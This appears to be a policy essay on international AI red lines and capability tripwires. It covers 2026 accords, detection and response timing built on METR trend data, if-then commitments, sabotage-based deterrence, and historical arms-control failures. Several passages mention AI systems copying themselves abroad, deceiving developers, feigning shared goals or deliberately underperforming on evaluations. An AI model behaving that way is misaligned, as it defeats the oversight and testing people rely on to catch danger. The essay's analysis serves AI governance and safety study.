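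An external auditor could be a useful detector, because it might see test results that a regulator would not. But the reported terms do not include a capability or behaviour that all six companies must avoid, so each auditor may only check a company against that company's own rules. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee can halt the project but does not have to. The accord also covers only companies, so it provides no information about a foreign rival.

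The second agreement was the Paris Call, which President Macron of France presented on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

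The Paris signatories promised several detection measures. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they will build a common framework for testing models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and strengthen the reporting of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter more than the other measures because an employee may be the only person willing to reveal a test result that managers want to hide. But the most advanced laboratories are in the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to open such a channel.

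The developers also promised mechanisms to interrupt their models' operation. They therefore have means of detecting and responding to danger, but no agreed result that would oblige them to interrupt a model. A company could keep every promise and still continue running a model that its own published results showed had become dangerous. CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc likewise found no shared risk limits in it.

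Macron later argued, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, that access to markets should depend on accepting the declaration's principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would put pressure on those who had not signed. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. His proposal has the same weakness as the Beijing scientists' similar one, because losing market access would not put pressure on a secret military project that sells nothing.

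### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement that left out the United States and China would leave out most frontier development. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

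Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This arrangement relies on the country where something has gone wrong to notice the incident and then choose to tell its rival.

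A call between governments may be enough to handle accidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with one country's nuclear command network, and that country's government has minutes to decide whether the other country has attacked. A call to explain that the operation was unauthorised could stop a retaliation that neither side wants, even if nobody had foreseen the incident. But a government that had crossed a line on purpose would have no reason to call.

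Even in an accident, calling the other side only helps if they answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, attributes this to a system in which nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has decided how to respond. She thinks that can take days or longer, which is far too slow for the nuclear scenario.

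Two participants in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts have proposed more specific red lines. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to prohibit AI systems from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to decide whether to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to permit different things. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when Reuters reported on them in September.

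Trump and Xi then reached an understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public knows its terms mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, none of the written statements issued after the talks included the agreement.

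China's official account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it.

The Shenzhen understanding is a use line, like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it covers far more. Bessent's wording is inconsistent about how much more. One half requires human involvement in every military decision, which would prevent an air-defence system from firing at an incoming missile by itself, while the other covers only major actions and would probably allow it. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes because the computer recommended them is involved in a sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic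 Council warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions people must make.

No one has announced how they would detect a violation or respond to one. A violation might be discovered only after an attack, and investigators would then have to work out whether a person or an AI had chosen the target. Of all these agreements, this one comes closest to naming something that both powers say AI must not do, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

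### The objections to binding limits

The American and Chinese governments both accept that AI is dangerous in some ways. They object to binding limits for different reasons.

Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He thinks AI is almost entirely good and does not want rules that would waste its potential. He was more accommodating after Shenzhen, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

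His other objection is that broad restraints could give China an advantage in its race with America. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters. Bessent argues that Chinese models are dangerous and already used for cyberattacks, and that America's best protection is to keep its own laboratories at the frontier. A red line that stopped an American laboratory would weaken that protection unless it also stopped the Chinese ones.

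This objection is much weaker if the United States can see whether China is complying, so it is partly an argument for verification, although the administration has not presented it that way. Verification would not resolve Trump's dislike of international regulation, because inspectors who could confirm China's compliance would also have to visit American laboratories.

China is more comfortable discussing AI in terms of arms control. Its foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that handles nuclear weapons, and its disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. The Straits Times reports that Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

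Beijing has some grounds for this suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Several plans for verifying an AI agreement begin by counting chips. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that Washington would also use a register built for inspectors to choose which supplies to cut off next.

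The Chinese military has its own reasons for caution. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. A government that believes this will hesitate to give up a capability its rival might be keeping.

### Limits in the middle powers' own laws

The governments behind the Call for Control mostly have to regulate models built elsewhere. They could write some of their international demands into their own laws, but few have done so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It covers risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models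 that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three of these areas. However, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A law against social scoring lets a court punish an agency that scores citizens without examining the model. But such a law doesn't cover a model that can copy itself to a foreign server until somebody uses it to do harm. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement "waits on harm", whereas a tripwire is supposed to trigger before harm occurs.

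Almost every evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on its findings. Such a body could discover that a model helps amateurs build a weapon and inform the developer, but it could not stop the developer from selling the model. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to evaluate their models.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. A government could, for instance, give its institute the power to keep a model off the domestic market until the developer fixes a problem. Anton Leicht, a critic they discuss, doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers this way. He points to repeated delays in carrying out the EU's AI law and thinks these countries would do better to govern how people use AI. His doubts are strongest for small markets, which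 a developer can leave, and weaker for the European Union. Even there, the law would apply to a model only when a company wanted to offer it to Europeans.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The last large meeting of the year on AI safety took place on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres asked governments there to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, and he preferred compatible national approaches to a single set of global rules. Berliner Zeitung described the result as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

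The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the more practical proposal of requiring an off switch in any AI her government buys. A small country could then shut down a system without knowing anything about the developer's laboratory or waiting for a treaty. The switch would not help against systems that Barbados has not bought. In Mottley's other example, an AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and she could only demand that the laboratory responsible pay for the damage.

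Many countries would struggle to respond at all. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said high-income countries have about 500 teams to deal with incidents of this kind, while low-income countries have six. An alert from an international institution would do little to help a government that has nobody to act on it.

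At the end of November 2026 there was no international agreement on AI red lines, let alone one with working enforcement, so the Global Call will almost certainly miss its deadline. The organisers set an easier target in their published plans, which was for governments to begin the process by the end of the year. Either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. The ministerial statement is still possible in theory, because France holds the G7 presidency until 31 December and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

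Guterres's timetable would move the work to late 2027, and he leaves office at the end of December. Earlier in November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) had called the choice of his successor critical because he is leaving at a decisive time for the global governance of AI. The new Secretary-General will take office with a request from about twenty governments for an institution that reacts to capability thresholds, but without any agreed thresholds. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest that agreement could take a long time. Governments have been discussing a limit there for years, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks to 2028.

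## The reasoning: when a tripwire works without foreknowledge

A capability threshold that triggers a halt to a training run, or a meeting of governments, is useful only if people can act before the danger arrives. They have to choose where to set the threshold, how often to test for it and how quickly to respond, though they don't have to predict when a model will cross it. Some combinations of these choices leave too little time to act.

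### The timing condition

Detection time runs from the crossing of a line until those who must respond know about it, and response time runs from then until the response takes effect. The margin is the time between the crossing and the point at which nobody can prevent serious harm any more. A tripwire works if

detection time + response time < margin

A tripwire that meets this condition will work no matter which laboratory crosses it, and whether the crossing comes next spring or in ten years. But it requires an estimate of the margin, which depends on how fast AI improves after the crossing.

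As an example with invented numbers, suppose experts can score a dangerous capability on a single scale, governments draw the line at a quarter of the level they consider dangerous, and capability doubles every four months. A developer whose best model has just reached the line is then two doublings, or eight months, from the dangerous level. In general, this margin is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/f), where f is the line as a fraction of the dangerous level.

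Now suppose developers test their models every six months, analysts need a month to interpret the results, and governments need three months to respond. In the worst case, a model crosses the line the day after a test, and developers don't test it again for six months. The response then takes effect ten months after the crossing, two months too late. With monthly testing, the response takes effect within five months, with three months to spare.

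If a crossing is equally likely on any day between six-monthly tests, the response arrives in time two times in three, whenever the next test is less than four months away. Governments could also keep the six-monthly schedule and lower the line. To leave more than ten months between crossing the line and reaching the dangerous level, the line would have to be below about 18% of that level, where it would stop more models that would never have caused harm.

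Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that tests twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one per year, and a developer that tests monthly has a 46% chance. Officials would probably want a second test before halting a large project, which would add to the detection time. A test can also miss a real crossing. With an eight-month margin, monthly testing can still work after two misses in a row, but not after three.

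### What METR's measurements imply

Measurements of AI progress can replace the invented doubling time. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The table applies each to the line at a quarter of the dangerous level and to the worst case for each testing schedule.

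| Start of trend | Doubling time | Margin | Six-monthly testing (304 days) | Monthly testing (152 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 393 days | 89 days to spare | 241 days to spare |
| 2023 | 131 days | 262 days | 42 days late | 110 days to spare |
| 2024 | 89 days | 178 days | 126 days late | 26 days to spare |

On the fastest trend, monthly testing still succeeds, but if one test missed the crossing, the response would be late. That trend is also the least certain. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and on an older set of tasks the same trend had a doubling time of 109 days, which would add 40 days to the margin. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

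ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less reliable, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error like that could undermine a tripwire more than a small error in the pace. Suppose testers underrate a model by a factor of 2.3. A model they place exactly on the line would really be at 58% of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every four months, that leaves a margin of just over three months instead of eight, which is too short even with monthly testing.

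Time horizons are only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and there are reasons to think they grow faster than the danger does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that AI agents do worse on messy ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real research tasks inside OpenAI was much slower between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the margin for a task as messy as making a biological weapon could be longer than the table suggests. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an AI agent that fails to break into a network can often try again.

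### When one advance uses up the margin

All of this assumes that capability grows steadily. Suppose instead that a new training method raises it fourfold at once. A developer at 24% of the dangerous level, just under the line, trains its next model and reaches 96%. At the illustration's usual pace, the dangerous level is then about a week away. More frequent testing would not help, because there was no model between 24% and 96% to test.

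*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an article linked to a piece in *TIME*, considers the possibility of another advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 innovation that made modern language models possible. Such an advance might make it possible to train artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, in a few months. The article concludes that regulation has to be in place before then.

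It would also have to apply before the model is finished. A government could require permission for every training run above a certain size and order tests during the run, perhaps each time the computing power used doubles. Testers might then see an unexpected leap in time to stop the run.

However, the size of a run is a poor indicator of this sort of breakthrough. If a new method gets four times as much out of each chip, a developer can reach the dangerous level with a run a quarter as large, which may fall below the size that requires permission. The regulator could lower the threshold, but only if it knew about the method. To protect against a breakthrough, a tripwire may have to be triggered by the research that leads to one.

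### A trigger on research

Research has no obvious point at which a tripwire should go off. The Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement relied on human approval, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An alternative is to measure how much AI speeds up the research.

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company reaches the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause. Nobody has to foresee which discovery will produce the speed-up.

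It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. In the autumn of 2026, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR found benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two falls inside that interval. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

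Outsiders cannot easily judge how much AI R&D is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

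A trigger on overall progress may also go off late. Cotra argues that progress comes both from better methods and from more computing power for training, so for AI to double the overall pace, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work, so on a simple economic model the work would have to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. She calls this figure very uncertain, though Anthropic employees gave a similar one, about twelve times, when asked informally how much more productive the company's best internal model made them.

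If she is roughly right, a company could set the alarm earlier by measuring how much faster its researchers work. Self-reports would be too easy to dispute, but there are other indicators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. OpenAI thinks governments should require laboratories to track and publish such indicators. Regulators could then monitor them, although OpenAI does not propose a level at which work should stop.

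Faster research also shortens the margin for every other line. If progress in the illustration sped up 1.9 times, the eight-month margin would shrink to just over four months, and monthly testing would fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a tenfold speed-up, in which AI systems do all the research and fit a decade of progress into a year. The eight-month margin would then shrink to 24 days. A government that needs three months to respond could not rely on testing finished models, so it would need to respond before research reached that speed.

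### One's own developers and the rival's

A government can apply the timing condition to its own developers without knowing anything about a rival. It only needs to know when those developers cross the line, how long stopping them will take, and how fast their models are improving.

States will keep to other red lines only while their rivals do too. Suppose two states stop at the same level and one secretly resumes work. If capability doubles every four months, the cheating state is twice as capable as the other after four months and eight times as capable after a year. If the honest state can tolerate a rival twice as capable, it has four months to detect the cheating and respond, but it does not need to predict it.

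The difference partly follows from who gets hurt. A state that loses control of its own AI system is likely to be among the first victims, so it has a reason to stop regardless of what other states do. But if it gives up an AI cyberweapon, it loses an advantage, and it will want to know that its rival has done the same.

Fear of falling behind can make even a line that protects a state from its own technology depend on what its leaders believe about a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. It contrasts this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

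### If-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how a line might bind a developer. He describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", an idea he helped develop with METR in 2023. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays its work until they are.

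His main example is a model that can advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model would reach the tripwire if its advice gave such a person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Its developer could then release it only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting that advice, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither should not even keep the model.

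People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who expect it soon will expect the protections soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also recommends starting the response when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is fairly near. This buffer creates the margin in the timing condition. Because nobody can ethically run a full test with a real weapon, developers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably a long way from the tripwire.

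The protections may take much longer to build than the buffer allows. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse every dangerous request, however a user phrases it, and securing a company against foreign spies could take years. Karnofsky expects developers to forecast when they will need these protections and plan for them. But the commitment does not depend on the forecast, since a developer that gets it wrong has to pause. Without that requirement, a developer surprised by its own model would have no planned response when the model crossed the tripwire.

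Karnofsky suggests an "escape clause" for voluntary commitments, which would let a developer drop its promise if someone who had not made the same promise was "close to building more capable models". This would protect a careful company from losing to a reckless one, and it might persuade more companies to sign. But it also reintroduces the problem of strategic warning, because to use the clause properly, a company has to know how close a rival is to a model that does not exist yet. If it overestimates the rival's progress, it will drop its safeguards unnecessarily.

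A government could write a narrower clause that requires, for example, proof that a rival has already crossed the line, with a short pause while an independent body examines the evidence. The government would risk reacting late, but a rumour alone could not end the commitment.

Karnofsky later proposed six possible triggers in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Listing triggers is easier than convincing others that a developer will stop. Strategists studied the problem of making such commitments believable long before language models existed.

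### Commitment and evasion

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by giving up some of their choices. A threat that would be painful to carry out is hard to believe if the person making it can easily back down. It becomes more believable if backing down is impossible or would do them serious harm.

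The same reasoning applies to a promise to stop. If a minister must decide to halt the country's leading laboratory on the day it crosses a line, everyone will expect her to look for a reason to wait. Work would stop without her decision if the laboratory's licence expired unless it passed a test. She could still ask parliament to change the law, but that would take time and would have to happen in public.

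Schelling also saw how easily people can weaken a limit through small steps. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagined a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth punishing. An AI company could similarly call each increase in its models' independence a small improvement on the last.

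The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states in a crisis often look for ways around an opponent's red lines. They exploit gaps and vague wording in those lines. Sometimes they use a fait accompli, taking what they want quickly enough that the other side must either accept the result or start a fight.

Developers could do the same with AI. A laboratory might build several specialised models, each below the line, that together can do what the rule forbids. It might keep an engineer in the room so that it can claim its system is not acting autonomously. It could also present a fait accompli by finishing a prohibited model in secret and then announcing it. Its rivals would then have to decide whether destroying the model was worth a war.

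A rule can close some of these gaps by covering the whole system a laboratory uses, including models that work together, and by measuring how much the engineer actually does. A rule against the fait accompli is much harder to write, because the rival's advantage comes from having finished before anyone noticed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence by sabotage as an alternative that does not depend on promises. It calls the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

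A state would escalate its response in steps. It would start by spying on a rival's laboratory, then secretly degrade its training runs, perhaps by tampering with data or making chips fail more often. If that were not enough, it would openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons. It would then use missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors doubt that states would keep an agreement to pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Armed forces want many of those capabilities, so neither side would expect the other to stop, and without verification each would suspect secret work. This is a serious problem for any red line that a state will keep only while its rival does, but a less serious one for a government that wants to stop its own companies from losing control of a model.

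Sabotage requires more knowledge of a rival than such a domestic rule does. The attacker has to find the project, judge that it threatens the balance of power and act before it succeeds. A late attack may be useless, because the developer can copy a finished model to another site. MAIM therefore needs detection, and probably some foreknowledge too. "Superintelligence Strategy" acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not rely only on spies. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets.

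MAIM also needs something like a red line. If the United States does not know which projects would provoke China to attack, it cannot avoid starting one. The authors list escalation thresholds among the problems that still need work. If both sides agreed on a line, they could know what would bring retaliation, and this might prevent an attack on a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. The paper emphasizes the risk that laboratories will learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, which would leave a missile strike as the only remaining threat. A state willing to corrupt a rival's training data might hesitate to bomb its territory, and the rival might count on that hesitation.

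*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states prohibit developers from publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Enforcing this rule takes much less espionage because anyone can see that a model has been published. Detection time is therefore close to zero, but so is the margin, because people will copy the model within hours. The rule works only if a government tests models and blocks dangerous releases beforehand.

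### Racing up to the line

Some critics fear that a line will encourage developers to get as close to it as they can. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* supports if-then commitments and proposes a treaty, and one reader of the article asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The article also claims that the most powerful countries would have an interest in checking on one another once they had signed. The same reader reasonably asked how they would do it, since a country may want to check on a rival without being able to.

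The best reply to the worry about racing is that the line should be set far from the point of danger. In the illustration, developers who race to the line are still two doublings away from danger when they reach it. They also gain less from arriving first if they have to stop there. Without a line, they would have the same reasons to race but no agreed place to stop.

This reply assumes that developers who stop at the line stay as they are. A laboratory could spend a year at the line buying chips and improving its methods, then cover the remaining distance in a single training run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with countries that are allowed to enrich uranium for power stations, and they estimate how quickly each could produce enough for a bomb. For AI, governments would need to base the margin on how fast a well-prepared developer could advance, which could be much faster than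 the past trend. They could also limit how many chips a laboratory may acquire while it waits.

### Would anyone respond?

People may also fail to do what they promised when the time comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a reasonable commitment in 2020 would have been to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The essay argues that companies should pause now, as though they had made the commitment then.

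Nobody made this commitment, so its imagined failure does not prove that a real one would fail, but it does show how quickly people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. That is a reason to write the rule early, with a specific test and a named person who must act on the result, and to expect companies to ask for a higher threshold as soon as their models approach the old one.

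A threatened response is also more credible when it is small. Few people would believe that a state will automatically bomb a foreign data centre after one test result, and doing so would be dangerous because the result could be a false alarm. A two-week halt to a training run is easier to believe because it is a smaller step and a mistake does little lasting harm. Governments could make the halt automatic and use the two weeks to repeat the test and decide what to do next. The halt would take effect long before the three months in the illustration had passed, so a slower political decision would be less dangerous.

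The hardware could even enforce the halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that need a fresh digital authorisation at regular intervals to keep working, which it proposes mainly as a defence against smuggling. If a regulator issued the authorisation only after a satisfactory test, the chips would stop by default. The paper also mentions off-switches that several states control together, which could extend the arrangement to a rival. But the rival would have to agree to run its best laboratories on chips that foreigners could help turn off, and it would want the same power over American chips.

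## Earlier red lines and tripwires: cases and experiments

States have drawn red lines around weapons for decades, and the organisers of the Global Call point to earlier treaties as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. But an agreement achieves little if nobody notices when a state breaks it, or if the others notice and do nothing. Four cases from the past fifty years show how often each failure happened.

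### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments and violated it from the first day. In the early 1970s it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines as cover for a huge weapons programme.

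Western governments had no reliable advance knowledge of this. Their intelligence agencies suspected certain sites but could not prove what went on inside, and the convention provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following March, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

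By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, had revealed much more. He had defected to Britain in October 1989, over fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Britain and the United States kept their complaints to Mikhail Gorbachev private, partly because they wanted his cooperation on other matters. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

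Of the four cases, this one has the most in common with AI. The same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention allows work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, so an inspector would have had to judge what the work was for. Checking stocks would have helped little, because a laboratory could destroy its anthrax before a visit and grow more afterwards. A secret AI project may be even easier to hide in one respect, because it might need only a few hundred people. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands, and even so no senior scientist defected until 1989. However, an inspector with access to a model could test what it can do without having to work out its developer's intentions.

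### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checked the declared stocks at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing missing. But from the early 1980s, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared, and in practice the IAEA visited only the places that governments told it about.

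Foreign intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, but not how far it had got. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the air campaign. Planners had missed most of them partly because Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation. Few analysts were looking for that method, because the United States had abandoned it as inefficient after using it for the Hiroshima bomb.

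Iraq's defeat led to the discovery. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors the right to go wherever they needed. In June an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. Inspectors working under the new rules took about three months to detect a programme that had gone undetected for about nine years under the old ones.

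The response was thorough because Iraq had lost a war. Inspectors destroyed or removed the equipment, and sanctions stayed in place. The IAEA also changed its approach to other countries. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report related activities such as making centrifuge parts. The protocol also allows inspectors to visit additional sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that are hard to clean away, so a swab from a wall can reveal work that has since moved elsewhere.

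North Korea showed that quick detection is not enough to stop a weapons program. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, and within months their samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. When the agency asked to see two more sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The IAEA plans its inspections of declared material around something very close to the timing condition. It defines a "significant quantity" as the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Plutonium metal might take a week or so, and low-enriched uranium up to a year. The agency therefore aims to detect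 a diversion of fresh plutonium within about a month and one of low-enriched uranium within about a year. The one-month goal is still longer than the time a state might need to convert plutonium metal.

AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A kilogram of uranium-235 is as useful to a bomb-maker this year as it was in 1991, and an inspector can weigh it. Inspectors can count chips too, but what a developer can do with a given number of chips changes as training methods improve. A model's capabilities aren't visible from the outside, so somebody has to test them, and the result depends on the testers' skill, the tools they give the model, and whether the model deliberately underperforms. Copying a model also leaves no gap in the accounts, as removing uranium would, because the developer still has the original to show inspectors.

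### The American red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of Syria's chemical weapons moving around or being used would be a red line for the United States and would change his "calculus". He did not specify how many weapons he meant or how he would respond.

Obama gave the warning because Washington knew that Syria had chemical weapons and feared it might use them. Reports of small attacks followed within months. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted firmer proof. By June it was confident that Syria had used chemical weapons several times, and it promised the opposition military support.

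On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States estimated that 1,429 people died, while British and French officials put the toll in the hundreds. Videos of the victims appeared within hours, and the American government published its case against the Syrian government nine days later. It disclosed that its agencies had collected signs of preparations during the three days before the attack. Nobody received a warning, and officials explained that analysts had pieced the signs together only afterwards.

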